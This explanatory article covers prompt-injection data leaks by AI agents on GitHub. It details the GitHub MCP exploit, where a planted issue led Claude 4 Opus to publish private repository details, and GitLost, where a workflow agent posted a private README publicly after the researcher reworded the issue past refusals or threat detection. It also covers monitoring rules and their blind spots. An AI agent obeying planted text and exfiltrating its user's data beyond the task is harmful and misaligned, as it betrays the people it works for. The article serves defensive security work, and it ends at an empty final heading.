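# Detecting prompt injection and data leaks through public repositories from an AI agent's API calls

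## How an AI agent can be made to publish private data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often with the credentials of the person or organisation it works for. Software developers use agents on GitHub, a website for storing and collaborating on code, to review changes, sort bug reports and write fixes. Many can read private repositories and write to public ones. An outsider can exploit this by planting instructions in text the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it may copy private material to a page anyone can open. The outsider doesn't need to break into an account, because the agent already has permission to read the private file and post the public comment. For the same reason, neither request looks wrong on its own.

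A defender can look for this in the pattern of the agent's calls and in the text of its public writes. An agent under someone else's influence may list and read many repositories in quick succession (enumeration). It may read an unfamiliar repository, meaning one that the task does not name and that this agent or user has not read before. It may also read something private and then write something public in the same session (a read-then-publish sequence). A session is everything the agent does for one task, from the user's request or the triggering event to the last call. A program can search the text of public writes for keys, passwords or passages from private files.

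### Tokens, tool calls and repositories

A repository holds a project's files and their revision history. GitHub's *About repositories* explains that anyone on the internet can read a public repository, while a private one is open only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organisation owns it, certain members. People can also post issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposals to merge a change) and comments on both, all of which are public if the repository is. A public write is any commit (a saved change to the files), pull request, comment or issue that people outside the organisation can read. Creating a public repository or a public gist, GitHub's format for sharing a short piece of text, is also a public write.

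The agent accesses GitHub through a loop. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, passes the user's request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments. For example, a call to a tool that reads an issue includes the repository and the issue number. A server translates the call into one or more requests to GitHub's API, the site's interface for programs, and attaches a token that proves whose authority it is acting on. GitHub's response goes back to the model as more text, and the model generates its next call.

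Many agents reach their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and GitHub publishes its own MCP server. GitHub's setup instructions leave users to decide which permissions they are comfortable granting. GitHub says that in the server's read-only configuration, an agent can read issues, pull requests and code but cannot push changes.

How much the agent can reach depends on its token. A personal access token replaces a password and can do whatever its owner can do, within limits the owner sets. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A classic token reaches, within its scopes, all the owner's personal repositories and all repositories in the organisations the owner can access. A fine-grained token covers the resources of a single user or organisation, and its owner can restrict it to chosen repositories and permissions, such as reading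 files without writing them. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they cannot be used to contribute to a public repository if the user is not a member. A developer who wants an agent to help with a stranger's open-source project, and who relies on a personal token, therefore needs a classic one, which cannot be restricted to chosen repositories. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, so narrow permissions reduce what an agent can leak but do not prevent it from reading strangers' text.

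### Who writes what the agent reads

Supplying that text on a public repository is easy. Everyone has read access to a public repository, and people with read access can open an issue unless the administrators have disabled issues, according to GitHub's *Creating an issue*. The lowest role, "read", also lets people join discussions, review pull requests and send pull requests from a fork (their own copy of the repository), according to the permissions table in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. Changing the files themselves requires the "write" role, so a stranger cannot alter a company's README, the file that introduces a project, but can propose a change in a pull request. A stranger can also write anything in the README of a repository they own, where an agent will find it if its task leads there.

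In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers ways to block some of these routes. Since February, they can turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, although others can still comment on existing ones (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub announced a setting that lets only collaborators open issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026), and in August it allowed trusted helpers without write access to open them too (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). These restrictions are optional, and a project that depends on bug reports from its users has good reason to leave issues open.

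Another approach is to filter what the agent reads while leaving everything visible to humans. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server that withholds text by authors who lack push access. Some tools return an error for an issue or pull request by such an author, and others omit these authors' contributions from their results. The mode is useless for an agent whose job is to answer the public's issues, because it hides those issues.

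### Indirect prompt injection and the three conditions for a leak

Text in an issue can steer an agent because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved content as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from (Simon Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Willison named this problem prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes as a command what the programmer meant as data. UT Austin's slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker controls the prompt itself, from indirect injection, in which the attacker controls a file, issue, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. Indirect injection is the form that matters for repositories. Models do not respond identically every time, so the same planted text may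 do nothing in one session and succeed in the next.

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is not yet a leak. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of the three capabilities that together make one possible:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can place before the model;
- a way to communicate externally that can carry the data out.

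GitHub's MCP server let an agent read private data, read text written by strangers, and publish what it had read. In May 2025, two researchers used a public issue to extract private information through the server, as Willison reported in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

Willison holds that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three elements of the "lethal trifecta", and that the outward channel is usually the easiest to remove. In a June 2026 note in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT for taking this approach. The mode limits outbound network requests by fixed rules and leaves the injected text in place. This remedy is harder to apply on a code-hosting platform. The outward channel there is a comment or a commit, which goes through the same API as the agent's legitimate work, so a network filter that lets the agent use GitHub also lets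 it leak data there.

GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* shows how much the risk depends on an agent's set-up. GitLab's automated flows run in a sandbox without external communication and can write only within one top-level group of projects, so GitLab considers the trifecta broken. Its chat agents can write to both public and private projects. GitLab states that, without strict tool restrictions, all three elements are present for these agents and security rests mainly on human approval. GitLab also suggests dividing the work between a reader agent, which sees the outsider's text, and a writer agent, which receives only the reader's summary and posts it. This keeps the planted text away from the agent that can publish, but it protects private data only if the reader has none to include in the summary.

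Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions into a design rule. At least until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, [C] it changes state or communicates externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check.

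Applied to GitHub, the rule allows three arrangements. An [AC] agent answers public issues with a token that cannot access private repositories. A [BC] agent works across private and public repositories but reads only content from trusted authors, which is roughly what GitHub's lockdown mode provides. An [AB] agent reads both strangers' issues and private code, and a person checks each post before it appears. Meta also allows an agent to change arrangements during a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet first, then make a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate before giving it access to internal systems.

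The [AB] arrangement depends on the judgment of the person who approves, and Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. Blind approval appears to be normal, judging by figures from Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, that Willison reported in August 2026. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, testers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the participants refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", which replaces most such prompts with automatic checks, would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If that result holds generally, planted text is a much smaller danger for the newest agents than it was in 2025. Willison wants more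 independent confirmation, and he doubts that such checks can catch an instruction that looks like an ordinary step of the work.

### Where a monitor can watch

When an agent has all three capabilities, someone has to monitor how it uses them. A monitor can read the agent's trace, which the harness records. It can run in a gateway, a checkpoint that the agent's tool calls pass through. It can also read the platform's audit log, which records who did what to which repository, and with which token.

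| | Agent's trace | Gateway | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Only if the harness passes it on | No |
| Arguments of a call, including the text to publish | Yes | Yes | In general only the action and the repository |
| Responses, including the text the agent read | Yes | Yes | In general no |
| Identity | Session, user and credentials in use | Credential that arrives with the call | Account and token |
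| Time of each call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions that bypass the gateway | If the harness records them | No | Yes, where the platform logs that action |
| Chance to stop a write | Yes | Yes | No |

The trace is the most detailed of these, and only the trace reliably contains the user's request. Without that request, it is hard to judge whether a repository is relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, similarly distinguishes gateway records, which show what action the agent attempted and with what authority, from harness records, which help explain why. The guide also lists tampering with safeguards and audit evidence among the failures to test for, which is a reason not to rely on the harness alone. The audit log has less detail than the trace, but the agent cannot reach it, and it covers routes that a gateway misses.

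An agent that uses a developer's personal token acts as that developer, and the platform records both sets of actions under the same account. Unless the agent has its own token, a monitor cannot easily tell fifty reads by the agent from a busy afternoon of the developer's own work. OpenAI therefore wants agents to have identities distinct from those of employees. GitLab does this for its automated flows, which run under a composite identity that combines a service account and a human user, but its agents in the editor run as the user.

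Recording the content of calls also has a drawback, because a log that includes every response gives anyone who can read it a second copy of the private files. OpenAI advises teams to keep the action, its destination, the approvals and the result, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. Following that advice makes one of the two detection methods harder to use, because a monitor can hardly recognise private text in a public comment without some record of that text.

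### Blocking before a write, alerting after it

A monitor can block, holding each write until the check is complete, or alert, letting the write through and notifying someone. GitLab's scanner for injected instructions offers a similar choice. Its "Interrupt" setting stops a request when the scanner detects an attempt, while "Log only", the default on GitLab.com, records the finding and lets the request proceed. Alerting is less disruptive because a mistaken alert takes a few minutes of attention, whereas a mistaken block stops somebody's work. OpenAI adds that obstructive controls drive users towards tools with less oversight, but it advises against relying on advisory checks alone for anything that must never happen automatically.

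Nobody can reliably take back data once it is public. Anyone who clones a public repository downloads every version of its files. If the owner later makes the repository private, existing forks stay public, according to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*. Deleting a comment doesn't remove the copies that people and programs have already made. The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, which makes the copies useless, but source code, a customer list or the name of an unannounced product can't be revoked.

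An alert after the write can still prevent the next leak in the same session if the response both ends the task and revokes the agent's credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid elsewhere, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. An alert on the private read is better timed, because the agent has to read the data before publishing it, and a monitor at the gateway can still hold the write.

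Three measures describe how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, and it falls as attacks become rarer among the cases the detector examines. The developers in Anthropic's test had a recall of 13.6%. A detector that flagged every public write would have a recall of 100% for leaks through public writes, but it would be impractical to use because it would also flag every harmless public write.

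## The GitHub MCP attack of May 2025 and the order of its calls

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) how a public issue could make an agent publish private data through GitHub's MCP server. They staged the attack on a demonstration account, so nobody lost real data. Willison discussed their write-up in a note of the same name. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), a blog series that also promotes Docker's own safeguard, retells the attack in more detail but introduces its cases as break-ins at actual companies.

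### The session, call by call

The demonstration account owned a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. The user had connected GitHub's MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, running the Claude 4 Opus model. The server's token gave it access to all of these repositories.

The attacker only had to open an issue on the Pacman repository that looked like a clumsy feature request. In it, the attacker wrote that the repository's author deserved more recognition, and asked for the README to include a section about the author, based on their other repositories, and a list of those repositories. The issue did not mention private repositories, but as Willison explains, asking for all the author's repositories was enough because the server could reach the private ones too.

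In Docker's account, the user asked the agent to "have a look at the open issues and address them". Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe what followed. Docker names two of the tools, `list_issues` to read the issues and `get_repositories` to find the other repositories. The commit has its own row in the table because a pull request can only propose committed changes.

| What the agent did | Repository named in the call | Relation to the user's request |
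|---|---|---|
| Listed the game's issues and read the planted one | Pacman | Inside the request |
| Looked up the owner's other repositories | None | **First departure** |
| Read private repositories | A private repository | Outside the request |
| Committed new text for the README | Pacman | The user wanted changes, but not this content |
| Opened a pull request with that text | Pacman | The user wanted changes, but not this content |

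The agent departs from the user's request when it looks up the owner's other repositories, because it doesn't need a list of them to fix a Pacman game. This assumes that the request limits the agent to the Pacman repository and that text written by a stranger can't extend that limit. Without this assumption, the lookup could count as part of the task, since the user told the agent to address the issues and a stranger had requested the list in one of them.

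The pull request named a private project, Jupiter Star, and disclosed the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that everyone can see a pull request in a public repository even before its text reaches the README, so these details became public without the owner having to accept the change. The exposure begins earlier, with the commit, because the branches of a public repository are also public. A monitor that held back only pull requests would therefore act too late.

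Some of the warning signs from the previous section would have been more useful here than others. The agent did enumerate repositories, but the account had so few that an alarm set for dozens of reads would not have gone off. The request did not name the private repositories, but their owner had presumably opened them many times, so only a monitor with a separate history for the agent would have treated them as unfamiliar. The read-then-publish sequence is clear, and a monitor that checked for it before each write could have stopped the commit.

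### Toxic agent flows

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner use the term "toxic agent flow" for an indirect prompt injection that sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. They distinguish it from tool poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the tools. GitHub's tools worked correctly throughout this session.

Each call also looks legitimate on its own, because the user's token permitted it. Arora points out in *Exfil through an approved tool* that the user had approved every tool involved, so a list of permitted tool names would have allowed the whole session. A monitor has to relate the calls to one another to detect anything wrong.

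In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) presented toxic flow analysis, a method for finding such sequences in advance. A program examines the tools connected to an agent and records how far to trust each one, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then builds a graph of the possible sequences and scores those that could end in a leak.

The company argues that a security review must consider every combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. GitHub counted 27 tools in its groups for repositories and pull requests alone, which makes 2^27, or about 134 million, possible subsets. That figure ignores the order of calls, which matters because an agent that opens a public pull request and only then reads a private file has not yet leaked the file.

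Toxic flow analysis can use data from running agents, but Invariant's preview scans the tools installed on a user's machine. GitHub's server, with its default tools and a broad token, supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the analysis should produce a warning for almost any such installation. The warning can help someone decide what to install, but it doesn't identify which past sessions contained an attack.

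### One repository per session

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also published a rule for live sessions, written for Guardrails, Invariant's product for checking an agent's tool calls. Its lines work as follows:

1. The opening line raises a violation, with the message that the agent can access only one repository per session, if all the conditions below it hold.
2. The next line looks for a pair of tool calls, one before the other.
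3. Two further lines require both calls to use tools from a set of "repo actions", meaning tools that work on a repository.
4. The last two lines compare the arguments of the two calls. The condition holds if the `repo` values differ or the `owner` values differ.

The rule compares owners as well as names because a repository's name is unique only within an account. A fork often has the same name as the original but a different owner. The rule doesn't analyse any text or need to know which repositories are private, so a gateway can apply it using only the names and arguments of the calls.

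In the Pacman session, the agent's first call is to the Pacman repository. When a later call is to a private repository, the `repo` values differ and the rule raises a violation. If Guardrails stops that call, the private files never reach the model, so the agent doesn't leak the salary or the relocation plan.

The lookup of the owner's other repositories is harder to handle, because a call that lists an account's repositories doesn't specify any one repository. Calls to some other tools can also leave it out. In GitHub's July 2025 documentation, most of the server's repository tools require both an owner and a repository, but both are optional for `search_issues` and `list_notifications`, and `get_me`, which returns the user's profile, takes no arguments. The rule ignores any tool outside its set of repo actions. If the set includes a tool that can be called without a repository, whoever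 writes the rule must decide whether a missing repository counts as a different one.

That decision affects how much of the leak the rule prevents. If the rule ignores the lookup, the agent learns the names of the private projects before any violation occurs. It can then put those names in the Pacman README, because the rule allows a commit to the same repository as the first call. The rule would have protected the salary and the relocation plan but not the name Jupiter Star. Treating every call that names no repository as a violation would protect the name too, but it would block harmless calls such as `get_me`. A better version would block only lookups and searches that cover the whole account.

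Docker wrote its own version as a script for its gateway. The script records the repository in the agent's first GitHub call and locks the session to it. If a later call names another repository, the gateway returns an error to the agent instead of passing the call on. Docker calls this policy "simple but bulletproof", but the test output it published covers only two calls, an allowed read from a public test repository and a blocked read from a private one. The output confirms that the comparison works, but it doesn't show what the script does with a call that names no repository.

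Docker's version must also match each call to its session. The sample configuration lets several AI clients use the same gateway, so a script that mixed up their sessions would apply one agent's lock to another agent's work.

### What the rule blocks and what it misses

Software projects often span several repositories. The one-repository rule would stop an agent from doing any of these ordinary jobs:

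- updating an application after reading the code of a library it uses;
- making the same configuration change in a dozen services;
- following coding guidelines that a company keeps in a central repository;
- copying a correction from a fork to the original project;
- finding a bug while working on private code and reporting it to the open-source project responsible.

The bug report involves a private read followed by a public write, so there is at least a reason to check it. The other jobs may use only private repositories, where nothing can leak to the public, but the rule blocks them anyway because it does not depend on who can read each repository.

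Neither Invariant nor Docker reports how often this would happen. If each session counts as one case, the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that use more than one repository. The rule therefore suits an agent with a narrow job, such as sorting one project's bug reports, that rarely needs a second repository. Developers who use a general coding assistant would probably turn the rule off.

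A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the attack suggested a more selective rule, under which the software around the model would mark a session as "tainted" once the agent had read private data, and then prevent public writes. This would allow work across private repositories but still block the bug report. GitHub has since taken a step in this direction with *ifc* (2026), a software package that defines labels for public or private and trusted or untrusted tool results but leaves enforcement to a separate service.

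The one-repository rule also doesn't prevent leaks within a single repository. A public repository can contain material that only its maintainers may see, such as security alerts, and an agent could copy this to the project's public pages without accessing a second repository. The rule also doesn't prevent other damage within the permitted repository, such as a harmful change to its code.

### Was the server, the token or the user at fault?

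Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the problem architectural and say that GitHub cannot solve it alone by changing its server. They argue that any agent using the server is vulnerable, whichever model it runs on, because text the agent reads during a session can change what it does. Safety training did not prevent the attack on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. They also say that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack.

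They give little evidence for the claim about detectors. They don't name the detectors or say how many they tested, and they give no success rate for the attack. Invariant also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The same article recommends Guardrails and the company's scanner, MCP-scan, and invites readers to an early-access programme. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) reports that the security company Snyk announced its acquisition of Invariant the following month.

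The claim is still plausible for an issue like this one. Some detectors look for instructions in text that should contain only data, but issues normally contain requests. A Hacker News commenter similarly noted that GitHub's coding agents are supposed to treat issues as instructions. The planted issue differs because it requests information from outside the project, and a detector can't recognise that from the wording without information about the limits of the task.

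Several commenters thought Invariant had exaggerated the problem. One argued that anyone who gives an agent a token should expect it to do whatever the token allows, and that a fine-grained token limited to the project would have prevented the attack. Another pointed out that Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user must first turn that safeguard off. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner mention this default but say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

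The critics are right about the token in this demonstration. The user owned the Pacman repository, so a fine-grained token for that repository would have let the agent address its issues but not open the private repositories. Beurer-Kellner agreed in the discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. He added that people want general agents without having to grant them access one repository at a time.

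Other commenters said the safer option can be inconvenient. One commenter could easily imagine a developer giving up on GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions and creating a classic token that never expires, and others admitted doing much the same. Another had created a second GitHub account for his coding agent and given it access only to selected repositories.

The argument about approvals is weaker. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that confirmation protects people only if they check the details of each action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. A user who checked every call might have noticed a private repository's name during a task about Pacman, but the low refusal rate in Anthropic's later test suggests that most users would have approved the private read.

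Some commenters blamed the server instead. One said it should never let an agent mix public and private repositories. Another asked how the server could connect two separate calls. Both the private read and the public write pass through the server, so it could record the read and require the user to confirm the write. However, it does not receive the user's original request or the agent's calls to other services. Invariant is therefore right that GitHub could not solve the whole problem in the server, but GitHub could still make this attack harder.

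### What GitHub has changed in the server

Arora found no official response from GitHub to the disclosure. In August 2025, a member of the public filed a report reproducing the attack, and it went stale without an official reply. The attack has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because Invariant did not present it as a bug in the server.

GitHub has nevertheless added several restrictions since then. It scans public writes for credentials, although this scan would not recognise a salary. It also made three relevant changes in December 2025. The server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and parts of code blocks that the web page does not display. This would not have helped in the Pacman session, because the planted instructions were visible.

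The same release lets users enable individual tools instead of whole groups. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also improves security, because an agent with no tools for writing to GitHub can't publish private data through the server.

That release also included lockdown mode, the filter on text by people without push access, which comes closest to addressing the attack. DevClass, covering the attack, had called a proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude". With the mode on, the server should have withheld the planted issue from the agent, but users have to switch it on themselves.

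In an independent test in August 2026, lockdown mode blocked an issue even though its author should have had push access. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes how the tester requested that issue and one written by an outsider, both from a repository he did not belong to. The server returned an error for both.

According to both error messages, the tester's token could not look up the author's permissions. The test therefore shows only that the server withholds the text when it cannot check those permissions, not whether the mode can distinguish an outsider from a trusted contributor. The owner of the Pacman repository should be able to make that check, but a developer who wants an agent to read the issues of somebody else's project may get nothing.

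In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the server would filter its tools by the token's permissions. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* explains that, for a classic token, the server hides tools that the token lacks permission to use. If the user signs in through the remote server instead, the server requests further permission when a tool needs it. For other types of token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses forbidden requests. None of these measures would have stopped the Pacman session, because the user's token already permitted every call the agent made.

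As of June 2026, the guide lists no setting that restricts the server to chosen repositories, so users still have to set that limit through the token or a gateway. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a related product that runs agents automatically on GitHub, has an `allowed-repos` setting, which GitHub says determines which repositories the product's guard policy applies to. Users can choose only public repositories or list specific ones, but the default is every repository the token can access.

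## GitLost: a workflow agent that answered a public issue with private files

Unlike the agent in the Pacman session, which worked for a person at a computer, an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows runs with nobody present. It runs inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for starting jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack it named GitLost, in which such an agent answered a public issue with the contents of a private file.

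### How an agentic workflow runs

A team writes a workflow as a Markdown file. The header sets the event that starts the agent, the agent's permissions, the model it uses and the kinds of write operation it may propose. Below the header, the team describes the job in ordinary language. A command then compiles the file into a standard Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) opened the product to public preview in June and suggested using it to sort issues, analyse failed builds and update documentation.

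GitHub's design assumes that the agent may misbehave. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a threat model in which an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse legitimate channels. The design therefore keeps the agent away from anything that can change a repository:

1. An event starts the run, and GitHub cleans the text that comes with it, for example by removing links to untrusted sites.
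2. The agent works in an isolated container with read-only tools. A gateway outside the container holds the GitHub token and passes on the agent's calls.
3. When the agent wants to write something, it stages the write as a "safe output". The team decides in advance which kinds to allow and how many.
4. After the agent has finished, filters check the staged writes against those limits and remove secrets, and a second AI agent looks for threats.
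5. If the writes pass, a separate job with write permission publishes them.

According to *safe outputs*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, a workflow that is allowed to comment can by default post one comment per run, on the issue that started it. "Safe" refers to this procedure, and a comment that respects every limit on number and destination can still contain private text.

The second agent is the step most likely to detect such text. By default, it looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets such as keys and passwords, and malicious code changes, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. It returns true or false for each, and a single "true" stops the run before anything becomes public. The run also stops if the check itself fails. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also lists policy violations, such as an agent acting outside its scope.

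Neither list mentions ordinary private prose. To catch a copied README, the second agent would have to recognise the request for it as an injection or as outside the workflow's scope. It sees the workflow's instructions and the staged output but not the live repositories. *Threat Detection* gives advice on false alarms, such as describing harmless patterns in the agent's instructions, but it doesn't report a false positive rate.

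### From an assigned issue to a public comment

In *GitLost*, Noma's research lead Sasi Levi describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

The researchers wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. Assigning the issue started the workflow, and the agent fetched the README files of the public repository, `poc`, and a private one, `testlocal`. It then posted their contents in a public comment on the issue. The issue also targeted a third repository, which was public but had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers.

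Noma used its own repositories (Expert Insights, *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, 2026), so no outside organisation lost data. The private README contained only a title and a few words of placeholder text, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which reproduces parts of the demonstration's public files. The agent's tools could have fetched longer files just as easily, but a model may be more likely to post a trivial README than a list of customers, and the demonstration did not test this.

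The workflow's header would have looked harmless to a reviewer because it gave the agent read-only permission for code, issues and pull requests, and the only kind of write it allowed was a comment. The access to `testlocal` came from a separate token. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow cannot read other repositories unless a team supplies a personal access token that covers them. GitHub's MCP server was also in read-only mode, but this did not prevent the leak because a different job posted the comment.

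GitHub's safeguards did not stop the leak, although Levi had to try variations of the issue before one succeeded. Accounts differ on which safeguard he had to get past. Expert Insights describes refusals by the model itself, while MCP Directory attributes the failure to the threat-detection step. If that step was running, as MCP Directory says, it missed this attack, but one miss isn't enough to establish its recall. The accounts also differ on the model, which Expert Insights identifies as GitHub Copilot and the header reproduced by MCP Directory lists as Claude Opus 4.6.

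It is less certain that a stranger's issue would have reached the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the gateway by default withholds content on public repositories written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. This filter covers the results of tool calls, while the text of the triggering event goes through the separate cleaning step. As documented, the filter would apply if the agent fetched the issue with a tool, but not if the issue arrived with the event. The configuration that MCP Directory prints takes the filter's level from a variable, so it does not show which level was set.

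An outsider would also have to wait for the issue to get an assignee. Levi says an automation assigned it, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. Whether an attacker needs only to open an issue and wait, as Levi claims, therefore depends on how the organisation handles new issues.

### What the run looks like to a monitor

Nobody was there to notice that the agent had turned to a private repository, and most automatic alarms would have stayed silent too.

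| Warning sign | What happened in the GitLost run | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | The issue asked about three repositories | No |
| Unfamiliar repository | The issue named `testlocal`, which the workflow did not need | Depends on what counts as the task |
| Unapproved outlet | The agent used the one kind of write that the team had allowed | No |
| Credentials in the output | The README contained none | No |
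| Read-then-publish sequence | A private read came before a public comment | **Yes** |

The second row shows a difficulty that is smaller in an interactive session, where a monitor can compare the agent's calls with the user's request. In a workflow that answers issues, the issue takes the place of that request, and this issue named the private repository. A monitor that treated the issue as the task would therefore consider the repository familiar. The monitor has to take the task from the team's Markdown file instead, but if that file tells the agent to answer whatever people ask, the monitor has little to compare the calls with.

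In other respects, a workflow is easier to monitor than a desktop assistant. Each run has a clear beginning and end, and a monitor can compare it with earlier runs of the same workflow file. The gateway logs the tool calls. Most usefully, the workflow posts the agent's comment only after the agent has finished, so a monitor can examine the whole session before anything becomes public.

A rule for this attack would hold the output if a single run met three conditions:

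- The run started from an issue, comment or pull request that outsiders can write.
- The agent read a private repository before it staged its output.
- The output would go somewhere the public can read.

GitLost meets all three conditions. The rule needs the triggering event, the arguments of the calls and the visibility of each repository, but not the text of any file. It should use the time the agent staged the comment rather than the time of publication, because every read in a run comes before publication, including reads that could not have influenced the comment. It should also check the comment's destination, since a team can direct comments to a repository other than the one where the run began.

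Teams can add their own checks to the threat-detection step. *Threat Detection* lists three files available to such checks: the workflow's prompt, the staged outputs and the proposed code changes. This rule also needs the record of what the agent read, which a team would have to supply from the gateway's log. In March 2026, GitHub promised that "in the coming months" it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of an item's author. Those controls could apply the rule without the team having to supply that record.

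MCP Directory recommends a simpler alert for any read of a repository other than the one that triggered the run. This alert would come before the agent had written anything, but it would also interrupt work that never leaves the company. In GitHub's June announcement, an executive at the car retailer Carvana praised the product for changes that span multiple repositories. The simpler alert would flag any workflow that reads several repositories to make such a change, but the three-part rule would not if no outsider could write the trigger or read the result.

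Some legitimate workflows would trip the three-part rule as well:

- A support workflow answers questions about a public library after checking the private server code that the library connects to.
- A triage workflow compares a public bug report with a private list of known faults and replies that a fix is on its way.
- A review workflow checks whether a stranger's pull request would break the company's private services.
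- A reply workflow reads the company's style guide from a private repository before it comments.

These workflows would trigger the rule whenever they read private files before replying in public, which they are meant to do. Their calls come in the same order as in GitLost, and only the text of the comment can show whether the agent disclosed something it shouldn't have.

### Remove the access or monitor its use

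Several developers argued that Noma had found a misconfiguration rather than a vulnerability. On the demonstration's issue page, one wrote that the researchers had chosen to create a token for private repositories and give it to an AI. Another, on Hacker News, compared the workflow to an ordinary build job that has access to secrets and runs on strangers' code. One critic noted that GitHub's documentation already tells teams to limit access to the repositories they need.

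This is the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. If the token does not cover `testlocal`, no wording in an issue can make the agent publish that repository's README. The protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and it raises no false alarms.

The alternative is to rely on the model to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones, which is especially difficult here. A Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* observed that programmers fixed SQL injection by separating the user's data from the program's instructions. An agent that answers requests can't make the same separation, because the user's text is supposed to be an instruction. Another commenter proposed limiting an agent to the permissions of the person talking to it, so an agent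 that answers strangers could read only public data.

GitHub's own *Security Architecture* supports this side. It acknowledges that staging writes does not protect against a token created with the wrong permissions. Staging only limits the damage a compromised component can do at each stage.

The `allowed-repos` setting prevents reads that a workflow doesn't need, according to GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*, but the example there permits every repository in the organisation. That pattern would not have stopped GitLost, because the public and private repositories had the same owner. The example in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* names a single repository, and a workflow limited in that way to `poc` could not have read `testlocal`.

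Monitoring makes sense for workflows that have a good reason to read private files. A team grants access once, in advance, but the need for it varies from run to run. The support workflow may need the private server code for one question and only the public manual for the next. Removing its token would prevent a leak, but the workflow could no longer answer questions that depend on the private code. A monitor could let most runs through and hold the doubtful ones.

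Monitoring also helps when a team has granted too much access by mistake. A single token for the whole organisation is convenient, and MCP Directory expects that some organisations have connected one to an agent that responds to public issues, though it gives no count. A team that has forgotten how much a token covers won't think to narrow it, but an alert the first time the agent reads a private repository would show the team the problem.

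The usefulness of the three-part rule depends on how often a workflow needs private files. If it never needs them, an alarm almost certainly indicates a real problem, but the team could have prevented it by removing the access. If it needs them every time, the rule fires on every run and can't pick out an attack. The rule is most useful for workflows that occasionally need private files, and for organisations that don't know what their tokens can reach. In GitLost, the agent didn't need to read `testlocal` to do its job, so least privilege was the better remedy.

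A team can also keep the agent's private access and restrict its output. Noma recommends limiting what an agent can post publicly, according to SiliconANGLE. GitHub supports labels as a type of output, and a triage workflow that could only choose labels from a fixed list could not publish a README. For workflows that must write free text, MCP Directory recommends human approval before a comment goes live, which makes the workflow somewhat less automated.

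### GitHub's response and the search for real attacks

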